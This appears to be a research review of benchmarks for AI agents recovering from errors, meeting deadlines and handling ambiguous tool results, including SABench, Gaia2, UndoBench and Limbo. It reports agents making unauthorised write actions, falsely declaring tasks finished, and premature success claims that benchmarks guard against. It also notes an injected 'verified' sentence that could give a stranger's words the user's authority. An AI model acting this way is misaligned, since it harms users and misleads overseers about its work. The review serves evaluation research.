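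Reading the log of the run helps, but the log has blind spots too. Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, gave the same language model either the log or tools for inspecting the environment afterwards. They used tasks on the command line, in a browser and on a desktop, many of them designed to provoke harmful behaviour. Of 127 confirmed harms, the model found:

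- 66 with either source of evidence
- 33 only by inspecting the environment
- 10 only by reading the log
- 18 with neither

Counting a run as harmful if either the environment or the log indicates harm catches 86% of the harms, compared with 78% for the environment alone and 60% for the log alone. It also produces more false alarms. On 86 harmless runs, inspecting the environment produced 14 false alarms and reading the log produced 6.

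A single judge given both sources did less well. It made about half as many tool calls as the judge without the log (12.6 against 24.1 in one set of 150 runs) and missed more harm. Setia and colleagues also describe a case in which the agent had deleted documents, and the judge that saw only the final environment couldn't tell a deleted file from one that had never existed. A snapshot from before the run would have shown which files had existed.

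### Other correct repairs and wrong annotations

Froger and colleagues assume that no two write actions are equally good. An agent fails if it contacts someone through the Messages app when the ground truth uses the Chats app. If the calendar allowed editing, moving the old entry to 16:00 and changing its address would be as good as deleting it and adding a new one, but only one of these repairs would match the action counts in the ground truth.

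A final-state check accepts both repairs if they leave the same entry, but it still requires a specific result. An agent that tells Kaida by chat leaves a different state from one that emails her, even if she doesn't mind which. Designers deal with this by writing instructions that rule out the alternatives, but real users seldom say which app to use.

People can judge different repairs without a fixed answer to compare them with. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026), raters watch recordings of two agents and choose the one that did more to reduce the harm. They consider how completely and quickly each agent reduced it and whether the agent caused new harm, for example by interrupting a service. This only ranks the agents, though, and both may have done badly.

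The ground truth can also be wrong. Running the annotated solution, as *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* did for all of Gaia2, shows that the solution passes but not that it does what the user asked. In ToolSandbox, one expert wrote the scenarios and another played the agent to test the milestones. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of unwanted side effects in office tasks, had three non-authors judge whether individual write actions were within what the user had authorised. They reached a clear majority on 78 actions, and that majority agreed with the answer key on 72 of them. On some other actions they reached no majority, so no answer key could have satisfied all three.

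### Crediting the repair while recording the error

*Task Success Is Not Enough* also shows how a score can keep the result and the errors apart. Each task in its benchmark, SABench, has a goal and a set of authorised write actions. The verifier repeats all the agent's successful write actions on a copy of the starting state. It then checks the goal and lists every action outside the authorised set:

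$$CD = \text{set}(W) \setminus (A_{\text{explicit}} \cup A_{\text{implicit}})$$

$CD$ stands for collateral damage, $W$ is the sequence of write actions, $A_{\text{explicit}}$ contains what the user authorised, and $A_{\text{implicit}}$ adds a few routine bookkeeping actions. Across 11 models, 12.8% of the runs that met the goal also contained an unauthorised write action. The figure falls to 4.1% when ambiguous requests are excluded, because those requests have no real goal to meet and the agent should have asked first.

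In the flat-viewing example, the corrected run would meet the goal, and the 15:00 entry would count as an unauthorised action. But deleting that entry would probably count as unauthorised too. SABench therefore records the error but gives no credit for the repair.

*DynSTEER* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes recovery in the score. It divides a run into stages that end at milestones, and a program or a language model rates each stage on up to seven dimensions, such as progress, safety and recovery. A stage contains everything the agent did on the way to the milestone, including failed attempts and retries, so the judge can see both the error and its correction. A separate check flags hazardous actions as soon as the agent attempts them.

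The evidence that this works better is indirect. When Shi and colleagues rescored runs of four models on 509 ToolSandbox scenarios, their measure of how well the scores separate the models rose from 0.027 to 0.050, but scores that are further apart aren't necessarily more accurate. Much of the increase seems to come from stopping runs that look hopeless. On a smaller sample, the measure was 0.053 with early stopping, 0.029 without it and 0.023 when the judge scored whole runs. Early stopping is a poor fit for a recovery test because it can end a run after a hazardous action or a long stretch without progress, which is when an agent might begin a repair.

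A score that credits repair and still records the error could combine these ideas. It would need a complete log of write actions from which the verifier can rebuild the state after each one. The annotation would have to say which actions the user authorised, and always allow the agent to remove its own mistakes. The verifier would then have to establish whether a later action corrected each error and whether anyone else had been affected by then. For the flat viewing, the result might look like this:

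| Run | Final state correct | Errors | Errors corrected | Errors that affected others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct at once | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrected error, private calendar | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Corrected error, invitation sent to Kaida | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stale cab | No | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is the hardest to fill in. SABench marks write actions that reach someone outside the user's organisation, and about half of its runs with unauthorised actions contain such an action. But a message can reach someone without being read, so a simulation would have to model when Kaida opens her email and what she does next.

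Averaging these columns into one number would let a correct final state make up for a serious error. *Beyond Task Completion* criticises existing scores for this and instead uses gates, which rule out success if certain violations occur. A gate that applied to every error would fail the corrected run, as the ARE Verifier does. It would make more sense to apply it only to errors that affected someone else or that the agent left uncorrected.

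If the score also serves as a reward in training, a corrected error has to earn more than an uncorrected one but less than no error. Otherwise the agent lacks a reason to correct errors or a reason to avoid them. The share of errors corrected shouldn't be rewarded by itself, because an agent could raise it by making many small mistakes that are easy to fix.

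## Deadlines and the agent's own thinking time

An agent can make the correct repair too late. If it cancels the old cab after the driver has set off, the user may have to pay for a ride nobody takes. Some tests therefore measure when the agent acts as well as what it does.

### Three kinds of time limit

A tester can set when the agent must act, limit the length of the whole run, or cap the number of steps or tokens. Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, did all three when they trained a small model on Gaia2's scenarios. Certain actions had to fall within a time window. A run failed if it lasted more than 30 minutes or if the model stalled for five minutes while generating. The agent could take at most 200 steps. Each call to the model could initially produce up to 6,000 tokens, but this limit could change during training.

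These limits reward different behaviour. An agent with a total allowance can finish as early as it likes, but an agent that has to act at a certain moment can also be too early. A cap on steps or tokens, like the one in InterruptBench's count of successes within $k$ actions, ignores real time, so a model gets the same score on slow servers as on fast ones. How long a cab driver waits doesn't depend on how many tokens the agent has used, so a test of whether an agent cancels in time has to keep the clock running while the model is thinking.

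### How the simulated clock runs

Gaia2 counts the time a model takes to generate a response. Timing each response directly would also include delays from server outages and rate limits, which restrict how many requests a customer can send. So Froger and colleagues pause the simulation while the model responds, then advance the clock by a simulated generation time. This should exclude outages, but the normal speed of the provider's servers still affects the time counted.

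The agent can wait for the next notification, pause for a set number of seconds, or ask for the current time. The simulation fast-forwards through such a pause, but the simulated clock counts it in full.

### Gaia2's Time split

To keep annotation and testing manageable, each scenario in the Time split must be solvable within five minutes. The agent has to act at a set time or after an event, either once or repeatedly:

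| Trigger | Once | Repeatedly |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | Send Jo a follow-up in two minutes if she hasn't replied | Every minute for four minutes, delete new emails |
| Event | Buy red running shoes as soon as they are available in size 6 for under $100 | For two minutes, delete any email that mentions "Black Friday" as soon as it arrives |

Sometimes the deadline applies to another person. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* describes a Gaia2 scenario in which the agent emails Deniz Öztürk about an evening at a wine bar and should book a cab only if Deniz confirms within three minutes. An email from someone else arrives first, so the agent has to work out whether it matters and then keep waiting.

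For a time-sensitive action, annotators specify a delay $\Delta t$ after the event or action it depends on. The agent's matching action must then fall within

$$[\Delta t - 5\text{ s},\ \Delta t + 25\text{ s}]$$

(Another passage in the paper says the window is centred on the annotated time, which doesn't fit these figures.) The verifier skips this check if the delay is one second or less, so annotators enter two seconds for actions the agent should take "immediately", which gives the agent up to 27 seconds to act.

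Measuring the delay from an earlier action can let lateness build up. Suppose the user wants a message sent every 30 seconds, and the annotation times each message from the one before it. An agent that sends them 50 seconds apart would meet every window, even though its fifth message would be well over a minute late.

### A cab to cancel after three minutes

Suppose the user also tells the flat-viewing agent that if Kaida asks for another flat, it should keep the old cab for exactly three minutes in case she changes her mind, and then cancel it. Kaida's reply arrives at 10:00:00, so the agent must cancel the cab between 10:02:55 and 10:03:25.

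The obvious plan is to pause for 180 seconds and then cancel. But the agent needs one model call to request the pause and another to request the cancellation. If each call takes $g$ seconds, the pause lasts $w$ seconds and the tools themselves take no time, the cancellation comes

$$t = w + 2g$$

seconds after Kaida's reply.

| Time per call | Pause | Cancellation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 180 s | 10:03:20 | In time |
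| 20 s | 180 s | 10:03:40 | Too late |
| 20 s | 150 s | 10:03:10 | In time |
| 20 s | 130 s | 10:02:50 | Too early |

If the agent pauses for the full three minutes, it meets the deadline only if a call takes 12.5 seconds or less. A slower agent can still succeed if it allows for the time its calls take. It can estimate how long they take by asking for the current time, though that requires another call.

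If the user wants the cab cancelled immediately, the agent has no pause to shorten. An agent that needs three calls, one each to read Kaida's reply, find the booking and cancel it, has 9 seconds per call.

### Speed and competence in the 2025 scores

The best Time score in Meta's 2025 tests was 8.5%. The table compares the percentage of Time scenarios that selected models passed with their results on Execution scenarios, where timing matters less:

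| Model | Execution | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.3 | 5.8 |
| GPT-5 (minimal) | 31.9 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 (low) | 52.7 | 2.3 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 69.2 | 0.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.9 | 8.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking | 62.1 | 8.5 |

The labels after GPT-5 give its reasoning effort. More effort made it better at Execution and worse at Time, until it passed fewer Time scenarios than the much weaker GPT-4o. Extended reasoning didn't hurt Claude 4 Sonnet, perhaps because the Thinking version generated more tokens per step but needed fewer steps.

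Froger and colleagues also ran the Time scenarios in an "instant" mode, in which generation takes no simulated time. GPT-5 (high)'s score rose from 0.0% to 34.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet's rose from 8.1% to 26.7%. GPT-5 could evidently work out what to do in about a third of the scenarios, but was too slow to meet the deadlines when its generation time counted.

Comparing the two modes gives a rough equivalent of the conditional recovery rate. If Sonnet could also pass in instant mode every scenario that it passed when its thinking time counted, it met the deadlines in $8.1/26.7 \approx 30\%$ of the scenarios within its ability. For GPT-5 (high), the figure is zero. Both models still failed about two thirds of the scenarios or more in instant mode, where thinking time didn't count, so speed was not their only difficulty.

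The loss from thinking time also depends on the servers and the harness. The same model would do better on faster servers, so the normal score reflects both the model and the hardware that ran it in 2025. The harness allows only one tool call per model call, which slows the agent down when a scenario requires several actions within a narrow window. Instant mode removes this delay as well as the model's own slowness, since ten calls in a row take no more simulated time than one.

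To check whether the harness was limiting the models' scores, Froger and colleagues tried one that lets a model request several tool calls at once. Time scores changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. The average run of GPT-5 (low) became 207 seconds shorter, but its score fell from 2.3% to 1.0%. Because scores with parallel calls stayed far below those in instant mode, the researchers conclude that the main bottleneck is the models' own abilities, such as planning over time. That inference seems wrong, because instant mode doesn't make a model any better at planning. The gap between the two sets of scores must come mostly from the time that thinking takes.

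Running work in parallel can save a lot of time without improving results. In *A Two-Tier Perspective on Inference-Time Parallelism in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), parallel work cut DeepSeek-V3.2's average run on a smaller version of Gaia2 from 681 to 244 seconds, while accuracy stayed at about 7%. These averages include tasks that don't test deadlines, so they don't show whether the agents met more deadlines.

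### Newer results

In June 2026, 8.5% was still the best Time score on Meta's leaderboard, but newer models have done better elsewhere. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* reports results on 32 Time scenarios from October 2026. With a single agent in a simple loop, DeepSeek-V3.2 passed 21.9%, Gemini 3 Flash 25.0% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 28.1%. None of these is among today's strongest models. These results are only roughly comparable with those from 2025, because the set of scenarios is smaller and the harness is different.

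The choice of harness made a large difference. Gemini 3 Flash passed 37.5% of scenarios in the paper's own system, where a main model delegates work to other agents and those agents can ask it for new instructions at any point. The same model passed none in another multi-agent system, which adjusts its plan only after certain triggers such as errors. Adding agents can evidently make deadlines harder to meet. The improvement from 25.0% to 37.5% is only four scenarios, so it may be partly chance.

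The paper also works out how long a change goes unnoticed if an agent can take in new information only at the end of a stretch of work. If the stretch lasts $H$ steps and the change is equally likely to come at any point, the probability that the agent learns of it within $\delta$ steps is

$$P(\text{delay} \le \delta) = \min\left(1, \frac{\delta}{H}\right)$$

and the average delay is $H/2$. The argument applies equally to a single model call. ARE adds notifications only before each call, so if Kaida writes while the model is in the middle of a 40-second response, her message waits 20 seconds on average before the model can see it. That uses up most of the 27 seconds allowed for an immediate reaction.

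### Interrupting the model while it reasons

A harness could avoid this delay by interrupting the model while it reasons. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, tested how models handle such interruptions on mathematics and programming problems. They let each model produce its full reasoning, cut the text off at points from 10% to 90% of its length, and inserted either an order to stop and answer, a request to hurry, or an update to the problem. The model then continued from there.

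The models usually gave better answers the later they had to stop reasoning. But some kept reasoning inside the answer, which Wu and colleagues call "reasoning leakage". This could make the answer up to ten times as long as normal. In programming tasks, the extra reasoning appeared in code comments. A limit on reasoning tokens therefore doesn't guarantee a quick response.

Requests to hurry did little harm on easy problems, but on harder ones they lowered accuracy by up to 30%. The main cause was what Wu and colleagues call "panic", in which the model ends its reasoning almost immediately and gives a wrong answer. When the request came 30% of the way through the reasoning, panic accounted for more than 90% of the new errors. A request near the end of the reasoning could make the output longer, because the model used tokens responding to it.

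Updates caused the largest losses, up to 60% when they came late. Wu and colleagues had changed a detail of each problem in advance, and the update corrected it. Models often doubted the correction and kept working on the version they were first given, even though the prompt had told them to expect updates. Roughly 80% of the errors after updates at the 30% mark involved this "self-doubt".

Adding a sentence in the model's voice, stating that it had verified that the update came from the user, eliminated the loss on the two easier sets of mathematics problems and reduced it on harder tasks. With this sentence, finishing the interrupted reasoning usually took fewer tokens than starting again. But the model hasn't verified anything, so if an agent also reads other people's emails, a harness that added the sentence to the wrong message would give a stranger's words the user's authority.

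A model that usually reasons briefly isn't necessarily easier to interrupt. When Wu and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write only short drafts of its reasoning, its rate of panic on competition mathematics rose from 3.8% to 13.1% after a request to hurry at the 30% mark.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to current agents. The main experiments used open-weight models that are now old, because providers of closed models don't let outsiders interrupt the models' reasoning. The models tested also had no tools, so the worst they could do was give a bad answer. In the flat viewing, an agent with tools might panic and cancel the wrong cab, or doubt itself and keep the booking to Flat A even after reading Kaida's message.

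### Waiting for the right moment

An agent can also miss a deadline because it handles waiting poorly. *SentinelBench, a Benchmark for Long-Running Monitoring Agents*, by Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, tests this with 100 tasks on ten simulated websites, including an email client and a stock-trading site. Events follow a script, and most tasks fit into ten minutes. For example, the agent might have to watch a music site and like the first song whose lyrics mention "subway". The agent opens a contact page when it considers the task finished, and a database query determines whether it has succeeded.

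In 20 of the tasks, the event never happens, and the agent passes only if it is still waiting at the end. Without such tasks, an agent that knew when the simulation would end could report success just before then, whether or not it had seen the event.

Maldaner and colleagues gave three models two tools for waiting. One pauses the agent for a set time. The other compares the page with an earlier copy every second. It calls a model only when something new appears, and the model judges whether the new content meets the condition the agent is waiting for. GPT-5.4 passed 75% of the tasks with this second tool, the best result in the study. The median cost was $0.23 per task, compared with $1.17 for fixed pauses. When the researchers stretched the tasks to as long as 40 minutes, GPT-5.4 passed 69 tasks with the condition-based tool, at $0.48 per task, and 56 with fixed pauses, at $4.65.

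With fixed pauses, GPT-5.4 also gave up too soon. It passed only 70% of the tasks in which nothing happens, while the other combinations of model and tool passed 95% or more. It sometimes reported that it hadn't found the message it was waiting for when there was still time for it to arrive. In the flat-viewing example, an agent with this habit might cancel the cab before Kaida's three minutes were up.

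Fixed pauses can also make an agent late. An agent that checks its inbox once a minute may notice Kaida's reply almost 60 seconds after it arrives, long after Gaia2's window for an immediate reaction has closed. SentinelBench rarely penalises this, because its conditions stay true once met. Maldaner and colleagues say they haven't yet covered tasks in which the agent must act before an opportunity disappears.

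### Checking first or acting in time

Before cancelling the cab, a careful agent would make sure that it has the right booking and that Kaida hasn't changed her mind again. Across the models in Gaia2, higher overall scores went with more tool calls and more output tokens, and the ClawForge results suggested that agents resume interrupted work better if they inspect the existing state first. But every check takes time. For a given amount of checking, the probability of a successful repair is

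$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{correct}) \times P(\text{in time} \mid \text{correct})$$

More checks tend to raise the first factor and lower the second. Suppose the agent must cancel immediately and each call takes 8 seconds. Reading Kaida's reply and cancelling takes 16 seconds. One check in between brings the total to 24 seconds, and a second brings it to 32, which is too late.

The agent can do much of the checking in advance. If it has three minutes to wait, it can find the booking number and the cancellation fee, so that only the cancellation remains. But it can't know in advance whether Kaida will change her mind again, and it won't see a message that arrives while the model is generating the cancellation. A harness could mostly solve this problem with a tool that cancels the cab at a set time unless Kaida writes again first.

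Froger and colleagues suggest that future agents should answer quickly in routine cases and reason at length only when necessary. An agent making repairs could reasonably decide between the two by comparing the likely harm from a mistake with that from a delay. It can move a private calendar entry at once and check it afterwards, because a mistake is easy to undo. But cancelling the wrong cab may be worse than paying a late fee if no other cab is available that day. Gaia2 can't reward acting first and correcting later, however, because its verifier fails an agent that makes extra write actions.

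Neither Gaia2 nor SentinelBench reports how often agents undo their own earlier actions by a deadline. In Gaia2's published examples of Time scenarios, the agent mostly sends messages, buys things, orders cabs or deletes incoming mail. The agent repairs its own work in the Adaptability scenarios, but the annotation guidelines for those scenarios don't require a deadline for the repair.

One test could combine undoing an action with meeting a deadline. The cab company could allow free cancellation for three minutes after Kaida's reply and charge a fee after that, so the user's account would show whether the agent made the repair in time. Running each scenario both normally and in instant mode would then separate agents that can't work out the repair from those that work it out too late.

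## When the agent cannot tell whether an action took effect

Suppose the agent has booked the new cab to Flat B for 15:30 and then cancels the old one, well before any fee is due. The cab company cancels the ride, but its acknowledgement gets lost, as in the subscription renewal described at the start. The agent sees only a timeout, so it can't tell whether the request arrived.

### Why no fixed response is safe

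Suppose also that the cancellation tool takes no booking number and simply cancels the user's next ride. Each of the agent's obvious options can then go wrong:

| Response | If the company cancelled the ride | If the request never arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel again | The user loses the 15:30 cab | Correct |
| Undo the cancellation by rebooking the 13:30 cab | The stale cab is back | There are two stale cabs |
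| Do nothing | Correct | The stale cab arrives at 13:30 |

Undoing is less cautious than it may seem, because the agent doesn't know whether there is anything to undo and so can't be sure of restoring a known state. After rebooking, it still can't tell whether the user has one cab at 13:30 or two.

A better cancellation tool would take a booking number, which would make it safe to repeat the call. Repeating a call to book a cab is riskier, because each successful call normally books another cab.

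### Checking first and idempotency keys

The agent can often find out with a read action. If the list of upcoming rides no longer contains the 13:30 cab, the cancellation went through. If the cab is still there, the agent tries to cancel it again.

The other standard remedy is an idempotency key, a label that the agent or its harness attaches to a request. The service remembers the label. If a second request arrives with the same one, the service returns the result of the first instead of acting again. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the request itself:

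$$k = \text{hash}(\text{agent},\ \text{type of action},\ \text{contents},\ \text{time interval})$$

A retry gets the same key only if it falls in the same time interval as the first attempt. The service would treat a retry just after the interval ends as a new request, because its key is new. In *UndoBench*, Sah and colleagues leave out the time and derive the key from the task, the tool and the arguments. This avoids the problem with intervals, but if the user wants two identical cabs for a large group, the service will treat the second booking as a repeat of the first.

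Keys also work only if the service implements them carefully. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) examines a system that checks agents' tool calls against a policy and records them. Its keys work once the first attempt has completed and the system has stored the answer. But according to the code, if the database saves the record and the confirmation is then lost, the system releases the key, and a retry creates a second record. Saving the key and the record in one transaction would prevent this.

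### When checking cannot settle the question

Checking the state only helps if the effect is already visible. Suppose the agent tries to book the 15:30 cab and the request gets stuck in a queue. The call times out, the agent finds no new cab in the list, and it books again. A minute later the stuck request goes through, and the user has two cabs booked.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that checking cannot rule this out. The proof compares two situations that both begin with a timeout at time $t_0$: one where the original request never takes effect, and one where it takes effect $\delta$ later. It assumes that the service accepts no keys and that the agent always completes the task within a time $T$ when the request was lost.

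1. If the request was lost, the agent can only complete the task by sending it again, at $t_0 + T$ at the latest.
2. Let $\lambda$ be the time it takes for an effect to show up in a read. If $\delta > T + \lambda$, every read up to that point returns the same result in both situations.
3. The agent therefore also sends the request again when the original is merely late. Both requests take effect, and the result is a duplicate.

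An agent that never repeats a request avoids duplicates, but it leaves the task unfinished if the request was lost. The proof allows one exception, which is when the service guarantees that it processes every request within a time $\Delta$. The agent can then wait until $t_0 + \Delta + \lambda$ and check whether the action took effect, but few services publish such a limit.

If the request carries a key, the agent can repeat it with the same key until it gets an answer. The service acts on only one of the requests with that key, even if the original arrives late.

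Keys also help with redelivery, in which the network delivers a single request twice. The agent sees an ordinary success message, so it has no reason to check for a duplicate. Only a key sent with the original request can prevent the duplicate.

### How UndoBench measures recovery

UndoBench, published in October 2026, has 36 workflows in areas such as payments, databases and messaging. Sah and colleagues distinguish five points at which a fault can occur:

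1. before the action changes anything
2. partway through the change
3. after the change, but before the confirmation reaches the agent
4. after the confirmation, but before the harness has saved it
5. while the agent is compensating for an earlier action

The final environment state and a log of every tool call determine the result of each run. The log records separately whether each call changed anything and whether the agent received confirmation. For a lost acknowledgement, it shows that the call made a change but the agent received no confirmation.

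For $N$ of the paired runs described at the start, let $C_i$ be 1 if the run without the fault succeeds in pair $i$, and let $F_i$ be 1 if the run with the fault succeeds. With $D = \sum C_i$, the success rate without faults, the unconditional recovery rate and the conditional recovery rate are

$$\text{Control} = \frac{D}{N}, \qquad \text{RSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F_i, \qquad \text{CRSR} = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{N} C_i F_i$$

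The duplicate-effect rate is the share of all $N$ faulted runs in which some effect occurs more often than it should. For example, suppose the confirmation of the new cab booking is lost in five runs of the flat viewing:

| Pair | Without the fault | With the fault | What happened with the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Success | Success | One cab, everything else correct |
| 2 | Success | Failure | Two cabs |
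| 3 | Success | Failure | Two cabs |
| 4 | Success | Failure | One cab, but the agent gave up before emailing Kaida |
| 5 | Failure | Success | One cab, everything else correct |

The agent succeeds in 4 of 5 runs without the fault (80%) and 2 of 5 with it (40%). Its conditional recovery rate is 1 in 4 (25%), because this rate excludes pair 5, where the agent succeeded only with the fault. The duplicate-effect rate is 2 in 5 (40%).

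### What the UndoBench figures measure

The main study covers only lost acknowledgements. It uses 12 of the workflows and two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, for a total of 2,880 pairs. The agents succeeded in 83.54% of runs without the fault, and their conditional recovery rate was 46.72%. That figure combines three recovery methods:

| Method | Conditional recovery rate | Duplicate-effect rate |
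|---|---|---|
| Naive retry | 42.77% | 53.33% |
| Idempotency keys | 53.49% | 45.42% |
| Local log of the agent's actions | 43.89% | 51.67% |

Naive retry repeats a failed call up to three times after any error. The local log does little better because, in this study, it cannot check the service or reverse an action, so it mostly retries too.

These results reflect the services more than the models' judgement. Naive retry caused duplicates in all 400 runs on five workflows where nothing prevented them, but never on four others. Git, for example, does not allow the same release tag to be created twice. The keys accompanied every write action, but only three of the 12 services honoured them. The conditional recovery rate on those three was 100%.

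Sah and colleagues later ran the same workflows with two commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. Across both models, 79.20% of runs without the fault succeeded. With naive retry, the models did worse than the small Llama models, with a conditional recovery rate of 21.48% and a duplicate-effect rate of 58.44%. Keys raised the recovery rate to 33.20%. When the researchers made all 12 services honour keys, it rose to 97.24%, with no duplicates. In most of the remaining failures, the model gave an invalid response before calling any tool.

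The commercial models also faced faults at other points. On four workflows in which an action has several parts, their conditional recovery rates were:

| Method | Before the change | Partway through | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive retry | 77.17% | 0.00% | 43.13% |
| Idempotency keys | 77.42% | 0.00% | 45.98% |
| Check, then retry | 76.92% | 25.89% | 75.00% |

A fault partway through an action is the hardest to handle because the agent has to repair a half-finished change. For example, a tool might move a cab booking by cancelling the old cab and then ordering a new one. If it fails between these steps, repeating the call may fail because there is no longer a booking to move. Checking let the agent recover in only one of the four workflows, where it could see that a new service already existed and continue from there. In the Git workflow, a leftover lock file blocked further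 changes, and the method could not remove it.

Despite its name, UndoBench tests retrying much more than undoing. Sah and colleagues left compensating actions and checkpoints out of the comparison, and they haven't tested faults during compensation. Success also requires that no duplicate occurred, so an agent that booked two cabs and immediately cancelled one would fail.

Another weakness of the main study is that the action has always taken effect when an acknowledgement is lost, so an agent that never retries can't go wrong at that point. Sah and colleagues also tested checking before retrying in this setting, and it achieved a conditional recovery rate of 100% on all 11 workflows that the agents could do at all. But on seven of these, the method had no way to check and didn't retry, which would have left the task unfinished if the request itself had been lost.

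### Testing both possibilities

Condition C2 of *AGIBenchmark* covers 12 tasks that require a write action, such as submitting a refund. The first call of that action returns a status such as "pending" or "processing". Each task runs in two versions, one where the action has taken effect and one where it hasn't, and everything the agent sees up to that point is identical in both. An agent that always retries or never retries will therefore fail in one of the two versions.

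The 15 small open-weight models made 180 runs of each version. They completed 67 when the action had taken effect and 14 when it hadn't. In the matching normal runs, they completed 70 of 180. Gemma 4 31B, one of the two best models, completed 11 of the 12 tasks in the normal runs, 10 when the action had taken effect and 2 when it hadn't.

According to the logs, the difference comes from what the agent did after the ambiguous reply, which it received in 310 of the 360 runs. It checked the affected item first in 63 of these runs and repeated the action first in 12. In the other 235 it did neither, and in 214 of those it submitted the task as finished. None of the runs without a check or a retry succeeded when the action had not taken effect.

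Duplicates were rare by comparison. When the action had taken effect and the agent saw the ambiguous reply, it broke a process rule in 17 of 157 runs, and that count includes every duplicate. Naive retry in UndoBench failed by repeating actions, but these agents mostly failed by doing too little. One likely reason is the wording of the reply. An agent that reads "your cancellation is being processed" may assume the cancellation worked and see no reason to look at the list of rides again, whereas a timeout suggests that the action failed.

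### Justified and lucky retries

Even with both versions, a correct result doesn't show that the agent had good reason to retry. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, score the decision separately from its outcome. A call has timed out and a read shows no effect. That is compatible with three situations:

- The request failed for good.
- It is still running and will take effect later.
- It has taken effect, but the read is out of date.

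Let $W$ be the set of situations compatible with what the agent has seen and knows about the tool. A retry is justified if

$$\text{a valid key protects it} \quad \text{or} \quad \forall w \in W:\ \text{the original request has ended without effect in } w$$

Without a key, a retry after such a read is unjustified, but it still turns out well if the request happens to have permanently failed. Liu and colleagues identify these lucky retries by working out the consequences of every decision in all three situations.

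The tasks come from software development, such as creating an issue or a release. In one experiment, the prompt contains the original request's key and explains that reusing it is safe. It also shows a second key, labelled "Candidate recovery key", which offers no protection. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the right key in 10 of 40 decisions, used the wrong one in 11 and left the matter unresolved in 19. Across the three situations, 41 of the 120 outcomes were correct and complete. Retries with the right key account for 30 of these. The other 11 were retries with the wrong key that succeeded by luck, because the original request had failed for good. If the test had included only that situation, Luna would have scored 21 successes out of 40 instead of 10.

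Luna's choice depended heavily on the label. When the useless key was labelled "Alternative key string", Luna reused the right key in 39 of 40 decisions. When it was labelled "Unrelated key string (not a recommendation)", Luna reused the right key in only 22 and left the other 18 unresolved. Neither label led to duplicates, so a score based on duplicates alone would not show the difference. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra reused the right key every time, whatever the label. All three models answered without extended reasoning, which may have made Luna easier to mislead.

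### Limbo's results by model

Li's benchmark, Limbo (September 2026), tests agents on whole tasks in six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment. A timeout looks the same to the agent whether the request was lost, took effect or is still on its way. Time is simulated, and late requests take effect 90 seconds after the agent sends them. The agent can move the clock forward by waiting, or ask a simulated human operator, who replies after 15 minutes with what really happened. Limbo scores agents using a log of all effects, and a duplicate counts even if the agent later reverses it, for example by refunding a double charge.

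The table shows how often selected models caused duplicates. The first column combines three faults that an immediate check can resolve: lost acknowledgements, error messages for actions that took effect, and interrupted batches.

| Model | Faults a check can resolve | Late request | Redelivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 25% | 74% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0% | 46% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 65% | 74% |
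| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 68% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14% | 59% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 21% | 71% | 75% |
| MAI-Code 1.1 Flash | 43% | 70% | 75% |

(Liu and colleagues quote the late-request figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and they match Li's table.)

The strongest models have practically solved the ordinary lost acknowledgement. They check before they retry, and they also complete the task when the request was really lost. But when a request is delayed, the check finds nothing and they send it again. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before repeating the request still caused a duplicate. Nearly all of them were using services whose reads lag behind writes, and they waited for the documented lag as if the original request had already been processed.

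GPT-6 Astra does better with late requests partly because it sometimes asks the operator. In the 84 runs where agents never repeated the request, they avoided duplicates and completed the task 99% of the time. Agents were also more careful when they had no way to check whether the request had taken effect. They caused duplicates in 13% of runs on services without a suitable read action, compared with about 30% on services that had one but no keys. They usually asked the operator when there was no read action, but when there was one, they trusted a result that could be out of date.

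These figures may be somewhat optimistic, because every task told the agent to perform each action exactly once. When Li removed that instruction for six models, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% for faults that a check can resolve, and from 58% to 71% for late requests.

### Better models or better tools

Li also changed the tools while keeping the same models. Originally, only billing and one social media platform accepted keys. When every write action that needed a key accepted one, four models attached keys in 98% of runs without further help. Duplicates fell from 61% to 9% for late requests and from 74% to 7% for redelivery. In the 432 cases where an agent reused the original key for a late request, it never caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or made up a new key for the retry.

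Waiting is a good substitute only if the delay is short and predictable. The next table shows the share of runs in which the agent completed the task without duplicates when a request was late. The delay was either fixed at 90 seconds or varied from 40 seconds to two hours.

| Approach | 90-second delay | Variable delay | Average time per run with variable delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent decides by itself | 39% | 34% | 2.8 min |
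| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 99% | 67% | 6.1 min |
| Wait 1 hour, then check | not tested | 84% | 49.9 min |
| Keys on every write action | 91% | 92% | 0.9 min |

The choice of harness made little difference. GPT-5.6 Sol caused duplicates in 35% to 37% of faulted runs in each of four harnesses, one minimal and three commercial or open-source. With keys on every write action, the duplicate rate was 0% in all four. Results were also almost identical across UndoBench's two harnesses.

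However, how a harness handles errors can matter a lot. When Li had the software silently repeat failed calls, as many programs do by default, the share of runs completed without duplicates fell from 72% to 50%. The model never saw the error, so it could not check. Another addition told the model that it would check before any repeated request. With this addition, GPT-6 Sol asked the operator less often, and its duplicate rate after late requests rose from 50% to 71%.

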